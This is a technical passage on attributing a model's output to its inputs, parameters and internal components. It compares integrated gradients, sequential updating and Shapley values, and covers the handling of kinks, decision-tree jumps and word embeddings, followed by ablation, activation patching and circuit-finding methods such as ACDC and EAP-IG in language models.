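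This assumption matters less when the steps are smaller. Take $L = \tfrac12(\theta_1 + \theta_2)^2$, starting at $(1,1)$, with a learning rate of 0.25. The first gradient step lowers both parameters from 1 to 0.5 and the loss by 1.5. Sequential updating attributes 0.875 of that fall to the parameter that moves first and 0.625 to the other, while the straight line gives each 0.75. If training continues until the loss is zero, the difference between moving first and moving second adds up to 0.33, out of a total fall of 2. With a learning rate of 0.025, it adds up to only 0.026.

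Averaging over the update orders at each jump, as IASU does, also gives 0.75 each. Straight-line integration and the Shapley value agree for every quadratic loss, because such a loss is a sum of functions of one parameter and products of two parameters. Most smooth losses are nearly quadratic over a short enough step, so the order of updating matters much more here than the choice between these two symmetric methods.

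Gradient noise, like the jitter of share prices, creates joint effects, because random batches change the parameters in correlated ways. Over a fixed amount of training (the number of steps times the learning rate), these effects shrink in proportion to the learning rate, whereas the covariation of share prices remains however often the insurer records them. But the insurer can replace monthly prices with daily ones for the same year, while a researcher who lowers the learning rate trains a different network.

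Noise can also make credits grow with no net change in the loss. With the same loss function, suppose the parameters start at $(0,0)$ and noise pushes $\theta_1$ to 1. The loss rises by ½, all of which is attributed to $\theta_1$. A gradient step with a learning rate of ½ then moves the parameters to $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, where the loss is zero again, and each parameter is credited with a reduction of ¼. $\theta_1$ now has a harmful total of ¼ and $\theta_2$ a helpful total of ¼. Each time the push and the step are repeated, these totals grow by the same amounts.

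Parameters with noisy gradients can therefore look increasingly harmful the longer training continues. This could partly explain the harmful layers that Lan and colleagues found, although they suggested instead that some layers lag behind others as the parameters oscillate. In this example, IG along a straight line from the initial to the final weights would give both parameters zero, because the loss is zero everywhere on that line. It would miss the noise and the correction that occurred during training.

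## What happens when the model is not differentiable?

A path method needs the slope of the function at almost every point on the path, and many models don't have one. ReLU networks have kinks where the slope changes abruptly, and the output of a decision tree changes in jumps. Language models take words as input, and there are no inputs between one word and another for a path to pass through.

### Crossing a kink

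A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the straight line from baseline to input usually meets kinks only at isolated points. The slope is undefined at those points, but finitely many points don't affect an integral. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, IG is 1 whatever slope we assign to the kink at $x = 1$.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that smoothing the kinks leads to the same answer. They replace every ReLU with a softplus,

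$$s_\alpha(z) = \frac{\ln(1 + e^{\alpha z})}{\alpha}$$

which is a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. IG for the smoothed networks then converges to IG for the original one, provided almost all of the line lies in a certain open set. Around each point of this set, the network coincides with a smooth function, and the gradients of the smoothed networks converge to its gradient. These gradients also stay bounded, because a softplus is never steeper than 1, so their integrals along the line converge too.

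For example, a network can compute $\max(x_1, x_2)$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$. With a zero baseline and the input $(1, \tfrac12)$, $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ all along the line after the baseline, so IG gives $x_1$ 1 and $x_2$ 0. The smoothed version gives them 0.863 and 0.069 for $\alpha = 10$, and 0.986 and 0.007 for $\alpha = 100$.

### Running along a kink

The open set in this result leaves out only a region of zero volume, but IG's path is a line, which also has zero volume and can lie entirely inside that region. This happens for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ when the input is $(1,1)$. At every point on the diagonal, raising $x_1$ raises the maximum, while lowering $x_1$ leaves it unchanged. The partial derivatives therefore don't exist anywhere on the path, so IG is undefined.

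Sequential updating still gives an answer, because it uses only values of the function. If $x_1$ moves first in each step, it raises the maximum to its new level and $x_2$ adds nothing. However small the steps, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0, and reversing the order swaps the credits. Stability also fails, even though the path is smooth. If the data for one input arrive slightly late, the other input is always ahead and gets all the credit. An insurer would face this problem with a policy that pays the better of two funds when both funds track the same index.

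Exact ties occur in ordinary image networks, many of which keep only the largest of several neighbouring activations. In a patch of uniform colour those activations are equal, and they stay equal as the picture brightens from black. The software has to pick a slope at the tie. Most programs set the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$. But $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ computes the same function and gives all the credit to $x_1$, which violates implementation invariance. Splitting the slope equally at each tie doesn't always fix this. If the code computes the maximum of three equal inputs as $\max(\max(x_1, x_2), x_3)$, then $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ get ¼, ¼ and ½ of the credit.

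Smoothing seems to offer a way out, because a softplus has slope ½ at zero for every $\alpha$ and so gives each of two tied inputs ½. But other smooth curves approach the ReLU equally well. One of them is

$$\frac{\ln(1 + e^{\alpha z + c})}{\alpha}$$

for any fixed number $c$. Its slope at zero is $1/(1+e^{-c})$, which is ¾ for $c = \ln 3$, and the credits for $\max(x_1,x_2)$ are then ¾ and ¼. Other values of $c$ produce every other split into two positive parts. Only $c = 0$ makes the smoothed function symmetric in the two inputs, so the equal split comes from the symmetry axiom and not from taking a limit. Averaging sequential updating over both orders also gives ½ each, for the same reason.

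### Credits that explode or flip

For $|x_1 - x_2|$, sequential updating may have no limit. Suppose both factors always have the same value, so the function is always 0 and there is no change to divide. Whenever both jump by $s$, the factor that is updated first still gets credit $|s|$ and the other gets $-|s|$.

Junike and colleagues construct a process in which both factors jump by 1, then ½, then ⅓ and so on, all within a finite time. Each jump goes up or down with equal probability. The factors converge because upward and downward jumps largely cancel, but the credits don't, because the absolute value counts every jump as a rise. After $n$ jumps, the factor that moves first has a credit of $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. This is 5.2 after 100 jumps and grows without limit as a finer grid captures more of them. Averaging the two orders in each step gives both factors a credit of exactly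 zero, so the problem disappears if the insurer averages before taking the limit.

The same function shows how sensitive IG can be to its input. Lundstrom and colleagues compare points just on either side of the diagonal, with a zero baseline:

| Input | Output | IG | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0.99) | 0.01 | 1, −0.99 | 0.01, 0 |
| (1, 1.01) | 0.01 | −1, 1.01 | 0, 0.01 |

Changing $x_2$ by 0.02 flips the sign of both IG credits and moves each by about 2. The flip is just as large for points closer to the diagonal, so IG is not Lipschitz continuous here: no fixed multiple of the change in the input bounds the change in the credits. The Shapley value barely moves, because the function's values at the corners change only slightly.

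Lundstrom and colleagues also prove that the credit cannot flip suddenly when the gradient changes gradually. If no slope exceeds $M$ and the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the credit for input $i$ changes by at most $M + \tfrac12 L r_i$ per unit of distance, where $r_i$ is the width of that input's range. A softplus network meets this condition, but its $L$ can grow in proportion to $\alpha$. When the network closely approximates a kink, the credit therefore changes so steeply that a user would see little difference from a sudden flip.

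### Jumps in decision trees

A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of thresholds, such as income above 40,000, and assigns a fixed number to each group. Lenders and insurers often use models that add up many such trees. The gradient of such a model is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. IG therefore gives every input zero even when the output changes, which violates completeness.

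Sequential updating needs no derivatives, so it works here. Let $f$ be 1 if $x_1 > 0.5$ and $x_2 > 0.3$, and 0 otherwise, and let both inputs rise evenly from 0 to 1. The output stays at 0 when $x_2$ passes 0.3 and jumps to 1 when $x_1$ passes 0.5. If the steps are shorter than 0.2, the two crossings fall in different steps, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0 whichever input is updated first. The Shapley value gives each input ½.

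| Thresholds for $x_1$, $x_2$ | ISU, $x_1$ first | ISU, $x_2$ first | Average of the two | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 0.3, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

For an insurer with a recorded history, attributing everything to one factor can be correct. Suppose a guarantee pays out only once interest rates and share prices have both fallen far enough. Whichever crosses its threshold last triggers the payment. A short delay in the data can't reverse the order of the two crossings, so the attribution is stable unless both happen at the same moment.

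When someone explains a model's decision, the order in which the inputs cross their thresholds usually comes from an invented line between a baseline and the actual input. For example, a tree might approve loans for applicants with income above 50 and savings above 30, with a baseline of zero for both. For an applicant with 100 of each, the line reaches the savings threshold at 30% of the way and the income threshold at 50%. Income gets all the credit because the decision changes only at the second crossing. If the same applicant had savings of only 50, the line would reach the income threshold at 50% of the way and the savings threshold at 60%, so savings would get all the credit even though the applicant had saved less.

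The scale of the inputs matters just as much. If the tree receives the square of income and compares it with the square of the threshold, the line for the first applicant crosses the income threshold 25% of the way along instead of 50%. It now crosses the income threshold before the savings threshold, so all the credit moves from income to savings. Yet the tree still approves the same applicants, because it only compares each input with thresholds. A tree never adds up its inputs as a network does, so Christiansen's axiom about curved rescalings, which favours the Shapley value, is much more convincing for trees than for networks.

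### Generalized Integrated Gradients

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, nevertheless keep the straight line and extend IG to trees, as well as to models that combine trees with networks. They worked at ZestFinance, a company concerned with lending in the United States, where lenders have to explain individual decisions. Their method has four steps:

1. Find every point where the line from baseline to input crosses a threshold.
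2. Between these points, integrate the gradient as in IG.
3. Where the line crosses a single threshold, give the whole jump to the input that has this threshold.
4. Where it crosses several thresholds at once, evaluate the function on every side of the crossing and divide the jump by the Shapley value.

Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ when $x_2 > 0.2$ and 0 otherwise, and the path again runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The output stays at 0 until both inputs reach 0.2, then jumps to 0.2, and this jump is attributed to $x_2$. The output then rises smoothly to 1, and the remaining 0.8 is attributed to $x_1$. Plain IG would include the 0.8 but omit the jump. The Shapley value gives each input ½.

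The third step is well justified. If we replace a jump in one input with a ramp, that input gets the whole change, however steep the ramp is and whichever path we take. But where two thresholds cross, different ramps give different splits. For example, if the ramp for $x_1$ begins where the ramp for $x_2$ ends, $x_1$ gets everything. So the fourth step needs symmetry to determine the split, as does a tie between two equal inputs of a maximum.

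For trees, the method gives the same credits as averaged sequential updating in very small steps along the line, without requiring a choice of step size. Crossing $k$ thresholds at once takes $2^k$ evaluations, which could be a lot of computation, but Merrill and colleagues found that typically no more than a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one threshold.

They also claim that their method is the only one that satisfies their axioms. These include completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry and a requirement that the credits depend only on the function's behaviour near the path. With a straight path, that requirement already excludes the Shapley value, which uses the function's values at corners far from the path. The proof also relies on an earlier claim that IG is the only suitable path method for smooth functions, and the original symmetry argument for that claim has a gap.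 So the theorem shows how to treat jumps once the straight path has been chosen, but gives no independent reason to choose it.

Merrill and colleagues object that Shapley values are arbitrary because they depend on how one defines the output when some inputs are missing. This is a fair criticism of Shapley values in general, but it doesn't apply once the user has fixed a baseline, because every missing input then takes its baseline value. Merrill and colleagues' own method also needs a baseline.

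One of their experiments shows why lenders want a method for combined models. A lender who plans to approve a fixed share of applicants cares about an applicant's rank, not the raw score, and rank is not a linear function of the score. Using data about forest types, they attributed a network's raw score to its inputs, then did the same for the rank, and scaled the credits so that the largest was 1. The credit for elevation rose from 0.755 to 0.947, and vertical distance to water moved from ninth place to fifth. The experiment shows that the choice of output matters, but it can't show that the credits are right, because nobody knows the correct credits for this network.

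### Slanted thresholds

The proof by Merrill and colleagues covers only thresholds on single inputs, but many decisions depend on a weighted score. Let $f$ be 1 if $2x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$ and 0 otherwise, and move both inputs evenly from 0 to 1. If we replace the jump with a ramp in the score, the slope in $x_1$ is twice the slope in $x_2$, so the credits are ⅔ and ⅓ however steep the ramp is. Merrill and colleagues recommend this split, which follows the direction perpendicular to the boundary, but do not prove that it is the only one.

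Sequential updating does not converge to a credit of ⅔ for $x_1$. With an even number of equal steps, the threshold falls exactly between two steps. Whichever input moves first in the next step triggers the jump, so averaging over both orders gives each input ½. With an odd number, the threshold falls in the middle of a step, and passing it requires the change in $x_1$ in either order, so $x_1$ gets all the credit. The averaged credit for $x_1$ therefore alternates between ½ and 1 as the number of steps grows.

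An insurer whose contract has a trigger of this kind can't rely on finer steps, even on a smooth path. It could use the ramp instead, but it would again have to decide how to smooth the jump. A ramp in $x_1$ alone, whose position depends on $x_2$, is the same ramp written differently, so it gives the same credits. But if the width of the ramp varied along the boundary, the split at any finite width could change.

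Trees can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of thresholds on single inputs. However fine the staircase is, the straight integration path crosses it at one edge, and Generalized Integrated Gradients attributes the whole jump in the model's output to the input whose threshold forms that edge. A tree and a weighted score that agree on almost every applicant can therefore receive very different attributions.

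### Words with nothing in between

A language model's output is usually differentiable with respect to its input word embeddings, so IG is easy to calculate. But the points between a word's embedding and the baseline don't correspond to any word, and the network wasn't trained on them.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes close to real words. Starting from the word in the text, their method

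1. looks among the nearest words for one that lies roughly on the way to the baseline;
2. adjusts any of that word's coordinates that don't lie between the starting word and the baseline;
3. adds the adjusted point to the path and repeats the search from the word it found.

It then multiplies the gradient at each point by the distance to the next one. The adjustments keep the path monotone but move its points away from real words. For DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 on the straight line to 0.229. More points can't reduce this distance to zero, because any continuous path has to leave one word before it reaches another.

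Sanyal and Ren tested the method on three models from the BERT family and three collections of film reviews. They removed the 20% of words that received the most credit and measured how far the predicted probability fell. For DistilBERT on one collection, the probability fell by 0.310 with the bent path and by 0.248 with IG. They report that their method beat the alternatives in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection.

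This advantage depended on the baseline. Sanyal and Ren used the padding token, which fills unused space in a text and whose embedding may lie near real words. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) instead used the mask token, which stands in for hidden words during BERT's training. With this baseline, plain IG beat the bent path on the same measure in all nine combinations. The choice of baseline mattered more here than keeping the path close to words.

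Enguehard's own method, Sequential IG, addresses a different concern. IG moves all the words at once, so halfway along the path every word is half masked and the sentence may have lost its meaning. Sequential IG moves one word from the mask to its actual embedding while the others stay as they are, then starts again with the next word. On the same measure, it beat IG in seven of the nine combinations.

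Despite its name, the method is not sequential updating, because it resets each word before moving the next. The credits for a word's coordinates sum to

$$F(\text{sentence}) - F(\text{sentence with that word masked})$$

This is the one-at-a-time change measured from the end, which can be calculated without an integral. Enguehard's calculations for 2,000 long reviews took about five days on BERT, whereas masking each word once gives the same totals with one run per word. The test may also favour this method, because the test also masks words in otherwise intact sentences.

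The credits for different words don't sum to the difference in output between the original sentence and a fully masked one. In one test, the discrepancy was 4.82 for sequential IG and 0.30 for IG with the same number of steps. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "excellent", masking either word alone may barely change the output, and both words then get almost no credit.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, propose another bent path whose points lie close to real words. They report better results than existing methods on almost all their measures for classifying sentiment and answering questions.

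All these paths still pass through points that no text can produce, which weakens the case for line integrals. Suppose each of two inputs can only be 0 (masked) or 1 (present). The functions $x_1^2x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ then agree on every possible text, but IG gives ⅔ and ⅓ for the first and ½ each for the second. Likewise, two language models could give identical answers to every possible text and still receive different attributions. The difference matters for studying how a network processes its embeddings, but not for finding which words led to the answer.

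The Shapley value avoids the problem if we treat each word as a single input and switch it from masked to present in one step. It gives ½ each for both functions. For a sentence of 25 words, the exact calculation takes about 34 million runs, but 100 random orders take about 2,400. Sequential IG with 50 steps per word takes 1,250 gradients, which is more computation than the 100 random orders if a gradient takes as much as three runs. Heavily masked sentences are unusual inputs too, since BERT's training hid only about 15% of the words, and models such as GPT-2 have no mask token.

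## How far does ablation inside a network fall short?

Researchers often want to know which parts of a language model, as well as which words of the prompt, produced an output. Most language models are transformers. Their main parts are attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and MLP layers, which consist of neurons and process each word separately. Each part adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later parts take as input. The model turns the final total into a logit, or score, for every possible next word. Some researchers also study learned features, which are directions in the model's activations that they find by training a second network.

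There are three ways to ablate such components:

- Single ablation replaces one component's activation, lets the later layers recompute, records the change in output and restores the component before testing the next. This is the one-at-a-time change measured from the end.
- Cumulative ablation doesn't restore the earlier components. It is sequential updating in one full step per component, run backwards.
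- Averaged ablation takes the mean of cumulative ablation over all orders, which gives the baseline Shapley value.

Activation patching is a form of ablation that replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another prompt. Suppose a model reads "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" and prefers "Mary" as the next word. A researcher changes the second "John" to "Sally", runs the model again and stores its activations. Inserting one attention head's stored activation into the original run shows how much the preference for "Mary" over "John" depends on what that head computed from the second "John".

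### Two components that do the same job

Let $f(a,b) = a + b - ab$, where each component is 1 when on and 0 when off, so the output is 1 if at least one is on. With both on, the methods give the following credits.

| Method | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ | Sum (should be 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative ablation, $a$ removed first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cumulative ablation, $b$ removed first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
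| Averaged ablation | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Gradient with both on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IG | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Removing either component alone changes nothing, so single ablation suggests that neither matters. Cumulative ablation gives all the credit to whichever component it removes second. IG gives each ½ because the slope in $a$ is $1 - b$, which falls evenly from 1 to 0 along the line.

If both components are necessary, as in $f = ab$, single ablation makes the opposite mistake and credits each with the whole output. Ablating pairs as well would reveal both mistakes, but if three components do the same job, removing any two still changes nothing.

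### Components in a chain

Ablating components raises a difficulty that ablating inputs doesn't, because later components depend on earlier ones. Suppose a component $c$ adds 1 to the output, and a later component $r$ reads that value and adds −0.4 times it, so the output is 0.6. Ablating $c$ also reduces $r$'s contribution to 0, so the output falls to 0 and $c$ gets a credit of 0.6. Ablating $r$ alone raises the output to 1, so $r$ gets −0.4. The two credits sum to 0.2, although the output is 0.6.

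Cumulative ablation gives $c$ and $r$ credits of 0.6 and 0 if $c$ is ablated first, and 1 and −0.4 if $r$ is ablated first. Averaged ablation gives 0.8 and −0.2. The order matters even though both components are linear, because the output is $m_c - 0.4\,m_c m_r$, where $m_c$ and $m_r$ are switches on the two components, and the second term multiplies the two switches together. Attributing the output to one layer at a time avoids this problem, since components in the same layer don't take input from each other.

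### Do language models compensate for missing parts?

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. In one example, when they ablated layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the predicted word. Researchers call such compensation self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues compared two effects of a layer on the logit of the predicted word. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far the logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers the direct effect was larger, although they had expected the total effect to be at least as large because ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones.

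*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same pattern for single attention heads, using a million words and word fragments of ordinary training text for most models. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the missing 0.3 counts as self-repair. For many heads in later layers, self-repair made up for part of the lost effect on average, but rarely all of it. The amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so that removing the head raised the correct word's logit.

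Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Let $S$ be that size before ablation and $S'$ the size afterwards. If no later head or neuron responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, which amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.51 from losing the head and rises by 0.30 from the rescaling, a net fall of 0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's effect.

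Self-repair in this sense does not prove redundancy. In the chain above, $c$ has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0.6, so Rushing and Nanda's measure of self-repair is 0.4. But $r$ follows the same rule before and after the ablation and cannot produce the output without $c$.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found evidence that much of what looks like self-repair works this way. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct answer. Ahmad and colleagues gradually changed the values of these core neurons from those for a true statement to those for a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how the contributions of 81 later components changed.

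For 68 of the 81, the contribution depended reliably and roughly linearly on the core's value. Lines fitted at three core values predicted the contributions at two others with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model (1 would be perfect). Of the 68, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the core's signal more strongly when the signal was stronger. Ablating the core therefore weakens opposition that was already there. Because Ahmad and colleagues selected components linked to words about truth and falsity, counterweights may be less common in the rest of the model.

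LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported. The two figures are hard to compare because replacing a neuron's value with its value from the opposite statement does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

Ablating several components together gives better evidence of redundancy. In the models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that small changes to both neurons at once affected later components by more than the sum of the separate effects. When only one neuron was disturbed, the other carried part of the signal. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) ablated blocks of a vision model in pairs and groups, and compared the results with random changes of the same size. It found that compensation depended on what the block had computed as well as on the size of the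 disturbance.

Compensation also depends on how many layers remain after the ablation. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) modified a language model in two ways and erased the joint effect of the modifications at different depths. When it was erased at layers 3 to 8, the later layers rebuilt most of what was missing, and the output measure changed by less than 0.01. Erasing it at layer 25 changed the measure by 0.04 to 0.06.

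### Removing connections one after another

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to perform a task. Researchers usually describe it by its edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. ACDC, an automatic search procedure, starts with the whole network and visits the edges one by one. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), ACDC permanently removes an edge if the model's performance stays within a set tolerance of its original value, and otherwise keeps it.

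ACDC is cumulative ablation with a yes-or-no decision at each step. For the redundant pair $a + b - ab$, it removes whichever component it visits first and keeps the other. This leaves a working circuit, which is better than single ablation with a cutoff, which would discard both. But the circuit omits the backup, and visiting the components in the opposite order produces a different circuit.

The tolerance has a similar effect even without redundancy. Suppose ten identical edges each add 0.1 to a performance of 1. With a tolerance of 0.25, ACDC removes the first two edges it visits and keeps the other eight, although all ten contribute equally. With a tolerance of 0.35, it removes three. If the tolerance applied to each removal separately, ACDC would remove all ten edges at a tolerance of 0.15, reducing performance to zero.

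The search is also slow. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every edge needs its own ablation and further runs of the model. Even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges.

### One gradient or several

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of patching all these edges at once:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a changed one, such as the prompt with "Sally". Store every component's output, $z_u$ for the original prompt and $z_u'$ for the changed one.
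2. Calculate one gradient of the loss $L$ on the original prompt. This gives the slope $\nabla_v L$ for the input of every component $v$. Here the loss is low when the model performs the task well.
3. For each edge from $u$ to $v$, multiply the change in $u$'s output by that slope:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u' - z_u)\cdot \nabla_v L$$

The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that saturation makes a single slope unreliable here too. Both redundant components get a score of zero. If the loss is the divergence between the patched model's predictions and its original ones, the slope is always zero at the original prompt, because the divergence is at its minimum there.

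Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the single slope with an average. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings $z$ of the original prompt with the embeddings $z'$ of the changed prompt and calculates a gradient for each of $m$ blends:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u' - z_u)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

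With $m = 1$ this is EAP. Hanna and colleagues used $m = 5$ and found that as few as three steps gave similar results. For the redundant pair, if both components rise evenly along the blend, five steps give each a score of 0.4 in absolute value. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the slopes at the middle of each step, which would give exactly ½ here.

### Which method finds better circuits?

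Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching of each edge on six language tasks in GPT-2 small. They tested a circuit by running the model on the original prompt while replacing the activations on every edge outside the circuit with those from the changed prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means that the model performs as well as it does without the replacements, and 0 means that it does no better than on the changed prompt.

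EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on all six tasks, but the gap varied:

- For naming the country of a given capital, EAP-IG was ahead by at least 0.2 at every circuit size.
- For matching a verb to its subject, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave too little weight to the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP layer.
- For the task with Mary and John, exact patching quickly exceeded 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off near 0.6. EAP-IG closed this gap when it used divergence as the loss.

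EAP-IG was better than EAP at identifying the few most important edges. But its errors were not consistently smaller, and across all edges its ranking agreed less well with exact patching. Averaging two gradients, one for the original prompt and one for the changed prompt, did about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. In these experiments, using gradients from both prompts mattered more than closely following the path between them.

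Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up a larger comparison in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They measured the faithfulness of circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and averaged its distance from 1 across sizes. The first four columns of results show this average, for which 0 is best. The last column shows how well each method separates true circuit edges from the rest in a small network whose circuit they knew in advance. In that column, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

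| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

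Exact patching did worst of the four real methods in three of the four columns where Mueller and colleagues could run it, although the others are meant to approximate it. They used fewer examples for exact patching because it was slow, which may explain part of the result. They also point out that testing each edge alone may not predict the effect of removing many at once, as the benchmark does. With the redundant pair, for example, exact patching scores both components at 0 and may leave both out of the circuit, while EAP-IG scores both above 0. An approximation can therefore be more useful than the exact quantity if the exact quantity doesn't measure what we need.

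The benchmark's average depends little on very small circuits. It gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so circuits with less than 2% of the edges make up only 2% of the range. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges, which may be why they found larger differences between the methods on the names task in GPT-2 small than the benchmark shows.

Later entries improved on these results by other means. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions.

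Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, found circuits without using a changed prompt. They wrote several paraphrases of each prompt and averaged the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights. Within each layer, they then found a few directions that accounted for 95% of these gradients. A head scores highly if it has a large share in those directions and its layer's gradients consistently point the same way. On twelve tasks in two small models, the method matched or beat the EAP family. It did so without completeness, since its scores are never negative and don't sum to any change in output. But the test itself used patching, so it still required choosing a changed prompt.

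### Following the activations along the input path

IG also extends to internal components more directly. Split the network into a first part $H$, which turns the input into a layer's activations, and a second part $G$, which turns these into the output. As the input moves along a path $\gamma$, the activations follow a path of their own, $H(\gamma(t))$. The conductance of neuron $j$ is its credit along this internal path:

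$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial H_j}\bigl(H(\gamma(t))\bigr)\,\frac{d}{dt}H_j(\gamma(t))\,dt$$

Lundstrom and colleagues explain that this is a path method for $G$, so the credits in each layer sum to the whole change in output. The internal path usually curves, even when the input moves in a straight line. Integrating along a straight line between the two sets of activations instead gives different results. Suppose an input $x$ rises from 0 to 1, two neurons compute $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$, and the output is $h_1h_2$.

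| Method | Credit to $h_1$ | Credit to $h_2$ | Sum (should be 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single ablation to zero | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Straight line between activations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with blended inputs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs falls short because it multiplies each neuron's average slope by its total change, and $h_2$ changes mostly near the end of the path, where its slope is largest. *CircuitKIT* says EAP-IG satisfies completeness, but the version by Hanna and colleagues doesn't in general. Blending activations instead restores completeness within a layer, but it takes more computation because each layer needs its own set of blends. Hanna and colleagues found that it produced circuits of similar quality.

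The straight line between activations passes through $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, a state that no input can produce, because $h_2$ is ¼ whenever $h_1$ is ½. Conductance uses only states that the network enters for some blended input. This advantage is smaller for language models, because a blend of two prompts isn't a prompt. The straight line may suit a researcher who only wants to know how the later layers use a given set of activations, because its credits don't depend on how the earlier layers bend the path.

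Conductance can also give credit to a neuron whose value is the same at both ends of the path. If $h_1 = 4x(1-x)$ instead, it rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0, so the output is 0 at both ends. Conductance gives $h_1$ a credit of −⅔ and $h_2$ a credit of ⅔, while patching either neuron changes nothing. These credits reflect how $h_1$ rises and falls along the chosen input path, so they are of no use to someone who compares only the two ends.

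Lundstrom and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier by setting neurons to zero in order of their average credit. In an early layer, removing the highest-ranked neurons first quickly destroyed accuracy, while removing the lowest-ranked first preserved accuracy better than removing neurons in random order. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference, perhaps because importance was spread evenly across the neurons.

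### What should replace a missing activation?

Like a baseline for inputs, a replacement value defines the comparison. Suppose a component is 1 on 80% of prompts and 0 on the rest, and the next layer outputs 1 if the component exceeds 0.5. On a prompt where it is 1, the measured effect depends on what replaces it:

- zero lowers the output by 1;
- the mean, 0.8, changes nothing;
- the activation from a random prompt lowers the output by 1 in a fifth of draws, or 0.2 on average.

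Many components never take the value zero, and Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation can strongly disturb LayerNorm. For one head in a small model, on the words where the head mattered most, zero ablation amplified the remaining signal every time, mean ablation did so 98.75% of the time, and random replacement did so 90.66% of the time. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct word's logit even though the head had been supporting that word. Random replacement avoids unusual values but adds noise, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 prompts.

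Ahmad and colleagues put all replacements on one scale. If a component has the value $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on its opposite, they assign a replacement $v$ the dose

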